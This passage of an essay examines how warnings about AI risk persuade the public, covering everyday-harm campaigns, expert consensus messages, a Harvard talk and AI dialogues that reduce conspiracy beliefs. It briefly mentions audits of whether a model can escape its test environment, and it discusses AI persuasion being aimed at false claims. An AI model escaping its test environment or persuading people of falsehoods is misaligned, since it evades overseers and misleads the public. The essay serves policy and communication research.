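Other tests support the same conclusion but have weaker designs. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent about three minutes on an article about superintelligence, and 52% then said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Asking people whether a text has changed their minds encourages them to say yes, and without a control group we can't tell how many would have said so anyway. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard event in March 2026,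 but these people had chosen to attend.

A warning about extinction can therefore change what people think and still rank last among the things they say would make them act. For example, a person might finish the Doomsday packet more worried about AI but less sure that anyone can test it, and decide that signing a petition would be pointless.

### Support for regulation without belief in the trend

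Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to start with concerns about jobs, children and relationships, and then use the resulting support to push for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Such a campaign could persuade a bookkeeper who fears for her job that the government should regulate AI, but she might still think that AI is improving slowly and that talk of extinction is silly.

People often support the same law for different reasons, so disagreement about time horizons doesn't always matter. Trippenbach and colleagues list several rules that would address both extinction risk and everyday harms: safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers. A law that required companies to test chatbots for harm to teenagers would establish inspection teams and procedures that a later government could use for more dangerous systems. Environmental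 policy grew in a similar way out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy, though Trippenbach and colleagues say this comparison is not a prediction.

Talking about everyday harms also avoids most of the obstacles to accepting a trend. The bookkeeper doesn't have to understand compounding or trust a measurement she can't check. And because AI's effects on work and children are serious subjects in their own right, the campaigner doesn't have to invent anything.

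But she may support the wrong rules. If she cares about her job, a tax on automation or a promise of retraining would suit her better than an audit of whether a model can escape its test environment. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves worry that campaigns about everyday harms could end in age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans that satisfy the public without addressing the larger danger, and that opponents could dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

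There is little reason to expect a person's concern about jobs to turn into a belief about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups, so a person's view of one only partly predicts their view of the other. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, reading about catastrophe didn't change opinions about AI replacing workers. Concern about jobs might still lead to concern about catastrophe, but neither experiment reports evidence that it does.

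Support won by warning about job losses may fade if those losses don't come. If unemployment stays low for two years while the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, a bookkeeper who backed the campaign out of concern for jobs will reasonably conclude that it was wrong, just when its organisers think the danger has grown. She will see every local firm that is still hiring as evidence against it. The organisers can't easily answer her by pointing to the trend if they have never explained it.

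### When the speaker's main worry is something else

A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs is leaving out her main reason for campaigning. Even if everything she says is true, listeners who find out may feel used, and they would have reason to wonder what else she left out. This could especially damage the credibility of claims about hidden processes, which people have to take on trust.

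They could easily find out, because Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy under the title *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, and any company that opposes regulation can quote it.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how many people find out and how strongly they react. Suppose 60% of listeners support a new rule after hearing only about jobs, and 50% would support it if the speaker also explained her fear of extinction. Suppose support falls to 30% among those who discover that she hid it. If a share $q$ of listeners discover this, her total support is

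$$60(1-q) + 30q = 60 - 30q$$

per cent. Once more than a third of them know, she would have done better to be open from the start. The numbers are invented, and none of these experiments told participants that a speaker had a different main concern, so the real losses could be much smaller or larger. The calculation also leaves out any harm to other people who warn about AI.

A speaker can avoid the problem by talking about both extinction and everyday harms. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and data centres, moves to the attack on Hugging Face as a sign of what is emerging,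 and ends with future catastrophe. Engagious says this worked with men and women of both political leanings.

Focus groups are small, and a dial records how people feel about a sentence, not whether they believe it an hour later. Still, the order of Engagious' three-part story has a logic that the jobs message lacks, because the attack on Hugging Face gives listeners one real case to connect with the warning that follows. To show them a trend, the speaker would have to add measurements, and the story has no part for them.

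Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that adding extinction to a message about present harms would do little to weaken concern about those harms, although they never combined the two in one text. The drawback might instead be that some listeners stop taking the speaker seriously when she mentions extinction. A speaker who says she worries about jobs, and even more about losing control of AI, may win fewer supporters at that talk, but they will understand the position they are backing.

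## Expert statements and long discussions

Most people will never analyse METR's data or look inside an AI company, so if they accept a claim about either, they are taking someone's word for it. Campaigners have therefore published warnings with long lists of expert signatures. Research on climate change suggests that telling people how many experts agree corrects their beliefs about the science but does little to increase their support for action. AI experts also agree with each other much less than climate scientists do. Longer discussions may change minds more, but the one study of a talk about AI risk has a weak design.

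### Why agreement persuades

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* explains that people often use expert agreement as a shortcut when they do not want to think a message through. They also prefer the combined judgement of several experts to that of a single expert.

The shortcut is sensible, but its value depends on how independent the experts are. Suppose each expert has a chance $p$ of being right about a yes-or-no question, the experts reach their answers separately, and you start with even odds. If $a$ experts say yes and $b$ say no, the odds in favour of yes are

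$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a-b}$$

If 100 experts judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a 60 to 40 split gives odds of about 3,300 to 1 that the majority is right. Nobody should be that confident when 40 experts disagree. The odds are too high because real experts read the same papers and talk to each other, so their opinions are not independent. If the 100 experts amount to only five independent opinions, a three to two split gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and unanimity gives 7.6 to 1. A layperson can therefore learn something from near-unanimity but very little from a narrow majority.

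### The gateway belief model

The best-known account of how such messages work is the gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested on 1,104 Americans. At least 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate, but in a 2014 survey only 12% of Americans put the figure at 90% or higher. The model has two steps:

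1. A message about the consensus raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. This makes them more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it.
2. These changes in belief and worry increase their support for public action.

Most participants read one of several versions of the message, such as a plain sentence or a pie chart, and a control group read none. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points. The paper also estimates how strongly each later change depends on the one before it. Multiplying those estimates along every path gives the effect remaining at each stage.

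| What changes | Implied change on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | +12.8 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | +1.5 |
| Belief that humans cause it | +1.9 |
| Worry about it | +1.3 |
| Support for public action | +0.5 |

People who read the message clearly learned what scientists think, but hardly any effect remained by the last stage. Even the half-point change may not be causal, because van der Linden and colleagues randomly assigned only the message. People whose estimates rose most may have been more willing to change their answers to every question.

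*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) found the same pattern in a much larger experiment, with 10,527 participants. Before they read anything, their average estimate of scientific agreement was 85%. Reading the consensus message raised estimates by 0.47 standard deviations, which means that someone who had read it would give a higher estimate than someone who hadn't about 63% of the time. The effects on people's own beliefs were between 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations, so the same comparison would favor the reader only 52 or 53% of the time. There was slight evidence against any direct effect on support for public action.

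Right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because they started further from the truth. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that experts' views only alienate the people who most need to hear them.

The method also applies beyond climate change. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the facts by 0.12. The results for climate change and genetically modified food were very similar.

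### What the signatures show

The nearest equivalent for AI is the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also signed.

The signatures are good evidence that serious people take the danger seriously, which is enough to answer someone who thinks the idea comes only from films. But the statement gives no probability or date and doesn't mention any trend. A researcher who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could sign it as readily as one who thought it was 50%.

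A list of names also doesn't show what share of experts agree. Five hundred signatures would be half of a field of 1,000 people but only 5% of a field of 10,000. Climate messages use a percentage, but for AI the percentage depends heavily on the question. In Field's survey, 77% of experts wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% called those risks overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. A campaigner and a sceptic could each quote a true figure from the same survey and leave opposite impressions.

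The choice of experts matters too. Field asked experts how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the risks are overstated. The few safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but many chose the job because they were already worried.

Accurately reporting what AI researchers think might even reduce concern. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, and the mean was 16%. When Rethink Priorities asked American adults that year about extinction by 2100, their median was 15%. The researchers' question covered more outcomes and set no deadline, so the gap would probably be wider on an identical question. Climate messages raise concern because most people underestimate how far scientists agree, but a typical American who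 learned the typical AI researcher's estimate would have reason to worry less.

Communicators could report the disagreement among experts instead of a single number, for example by saying that some put the risk near zero and others above 10%. People might find that less persuasive. In the 27-country test, some participants also read that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but this did not further increase belief or worry. The researchers suggest that 88% may not be high enough to convince anyone, though most people's estimates were already close to it.

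### Did the statement change anyone's mind?

Agreement with the statement was 59% in a Rethink Priorities poll of Americans in early June 2023, 70% in a YouGov poll of voters the following month, and about 40% in a 2024 poll of Harvard undergraduates.

These polls can't show whether the signatures persuaded anyone, because people may already have agreed with the statement. Rethink Priorities has a rough comparison from before and after its publication. In April 2023, it estimated that 71% of Americans worried at most "only a little bit" about AI in their daily lives, and in June it estimated 68%. A random person from the June survey would be more worried than one from April about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Many people may not have heard of the statement by June, and other AI news could account for a change that small.

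When Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed with the statement for their reasons, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. More signatures might lead them to reconsider by showing that leading researchers think otherwise. Signatures would be less likely to persuade the larger group who thought other problems mattered more, since AI researchers have no special authority on how AI compares with climate change.

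No randomised experiment seems to have tested whether a message about expert agreement makes people more likely to accept AI risk. The closest work, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), reports two preregistered experiments with consensus messages that promote AI. The messages raised people's estimates of expert agreement, and through these their hopes for AI and support for AI research. Perceived expert agreement may therefore affect attitudes to AI, but the effect may not extend to risk, which is less pleasant to accept.

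Researchers could test this directly at low cost by showing everyone the Center for AI Safety's statement, adding the signatories' names for one randomly chosen group and the results of a representative expert survey for another. They would also have to ask participants beforehand how many experts they think are worried about AI, to find out whether the public underestimates or overestimates expert concern.

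### An evening at Harvard

A talk can give people the argument as well as the speaker's authority. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

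Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Attendees answered the same questions on their phones before and after the event. In the main question, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

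The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the one above it. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

How much people moved depended on how much they already knew.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
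|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the differences arose during the event. Newcomers had the most to learn, while people who had heard the argument before had presumably already taken it into account. The climate message likewise had its largest effect on people who hadn't heard it before. But newcomers would also find it hardest to spot a weak argument. Their confidence in their answers rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience, which is a lot to gain from an hour with one speaker. (The drop among self-described experts comes from only two people.)

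The study can't show that the talk would persuade the public. The audience chose to attend an event about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die, and they arrived with a median estimate ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. They answered the second survey right after hearing Soares, when some may have felt obliged to agree with him. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. If everyone outside the 89 kept their original opinion, the average change across the whole audience was about three points.

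Without a control group, we also can't tell how much people's answers would have changed anyway. The organisers of a future event could randomly assign half the people who sign up to a talk this month and the other half to one next month, then survey both groups just before the second talk. That would provide a control group and show whether the effect had lasted for a month. It still wouldn't show how the talk affects people who would never sign up.

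### Eight minutes with a chatbot

A speaker can't answer each listener's private objection, but an AI model can. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this on people who believed a conspiracy theory:

1. The participant described a theory she believed and her evidence for it.
2. The AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised the theory, and she rated her belief in the summary from 0 to 100.
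3. She exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had her reasons and her rating and had instructions to change her mind. She knew it was an AI.
4. She rated her belief again.

A control group talked with the model about an unrelated subject. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first of the two main experiments, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Costello and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. Even if everyone who didn't answer had gone back to their original rating, the effect would have been 12.7 points. In September 2026 they published corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report in their summary a reduction of about 20% that lasted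 two months.

Most participants kept believing, though less strongly. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, that the needs that lead people to such theories remain. He may be right, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that facts can't persuade people who want to believe something. They are also a reason not to assume that everyone who rejects a warning about AI does so because they want it to be false.

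Costello and colleagues think earlier attempts failed because general rebuttals did not address the particular evidence each believer relied on. In a follow-up with 1,297 people, *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways, and the effect persisted under most of the changes.

The same approach could work for trend-based claims, because people reject them at different steps. The friend with the holiday plan would type her story about the trains. The model could then ask whether she doubts what AI can do now or how fast it is improving, and give her the evidence for that step. A leaflet would have to cover every step, and she might not read the paragraph that addresses her doubt.

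But these results may not apply well to AI risk. The dialogues lowered belief in theories that usually conflict with the evidence, whereas a dialogue about AI risk would have to raise belief in a forecast that experts dispute. Such a dialogue should work best on the present level of AI and its past growth, which have been measured, and less well on whether the growth will continue.

A chatbot is also an awkward messenger for claims about AI. Participants who trusted generative AI more changed their minds more, and someone who dismisses AI because a chatbot failed her is unlikely to trust one. She might still listen, since the estimated effect was between 7 and 14 points even for people with minimal trust in AI. She could also fairly object that a company that sells AI trained the model to describe its own power.

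### Persuading people of something false

Costello and colleagues told the model to "very effectively persuade" people that a theory they believed was wrong. Anyone could write the opposite instruction, so the same method might also be used to persuade people of something false.

Suppose equal numbers of people hear a true claim and a false one. A method persuades a share $s$ of those who hear the true claim and a share $r$ of those who hear the false one. Among everyone it persuades, the share who now believe something true is

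$$\frac{s}{s+r}$$

Suppose equal numbers of people hear a true claim and a false one. If a method persuades 20% of each group, 50% of the people it persuades accept the true claim, and doubling its persuasive power for both claims would leave that share unchanged. If it persuades 20% for the true claim and 5% for the false one, the share is 80%. A persuasive method therefore makes the public better informed only if it works better for true claims than for false ones.

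Researchers could measure this difference with claims that have a known answer. An AI model would argue to a random half of participants that METR's time horizons had grown since 2023, and to the other half that they had hardly changed. If both groups moved equally far towards what the model told them, the method would be no use for informing people, however large the effect. The researchers would have to correct the second group afterwards. They could not run this test on the claim that AI will cause extinction, because nobody knows whether it is true.

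An advantage of consensus messages is that a journalist can check a percentage against the survey it came from. But people can also be misled about expert opinion. *The gateway (mis)belief model* notes that disinformation can distort what people think scientists agree on, and van der Linden and colleagues describe how opponents of climate action publicly deny that a consensus exists. With AI, a true figure from one side of a divided field would be enough to mislead people.

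The moderator at the Harvard event put objections to the speaker, which should make a weak argument less persuasive. But a good speaker on the other side might have moved the same audience just as far in the opposite direction. Organisers could test this by holding two events with the speakers in opposite orders and surveying the audience after each talk.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Change in people's own beliefs | How long it lasted | Who took part |
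|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus message about the climate | 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations | Days or weeks, for estimates of scientific agreement | 10,527 people recruited online in 27 countries |
| Harvard event on AI risk | About 6 points out of 100 | Not measured | 89 people who chose to attend |
| Tailored dialogue about a conspiracy theory | 12 to 17 points out of 100 | At least two months | About 2,000 Americans who believed one |

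The dialogues had effects of 0.8 to 1.15 standard deviations, roughly ten times those of the climate message. Part of the difference arises because everyone in the dialogue experiments started above the midpoint of the scale and had plenty of room to change, whereas most people in the climate experiment already accepted what the message implied.

Reaching more people can make up for a smaller effect. A sentence that moves ten million people by 1.5 points changes average opinion in a country as much as a dialogue that moves one million people by 15. A sentence also fits into a news report, while a dialogue requires someone willing to spend eight minutes defending their view, which Costello and colleagues paid people to do.

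The Harvard event reached the wrong people for its purpose. Only 16 of the 89 people had heard little or nothing about the subject before, and 42 had heard a great deal or called themselves experts. The people whose views a talk would change most are the least likely to attend. A speaker would probably reach more of them at a library or union meeting where she had also been invited to talk about something else.

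All three studies mainly asked people to rate claims, so they don't show whether anyone could explain the evidence afterwards. A consensus message is the least likely to teach the evidence, because hearing that 97% of climate scientists agree teaches a person nothing about carbon dioxide. A talk or a dialogue includes reasons, but a listener can end up remembering only the conclusion.

She may be right to keep it, just as most people are right to trust their doctors. But someone who accepted the trend because a speaker seemed convincing may drop it after meeting a new counterexample or an expert who disagrees. A chatbot that ruins another timetable will not surprise someone who knows that a 50% time horizon allows for failure half the time. To see which kind of belief a method produces, researchers could contact participants a month later and ask what METR measured, how fast it had grown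 and why the growth might stop. People who didn't know which method each participant had experienced could then grade the answers.
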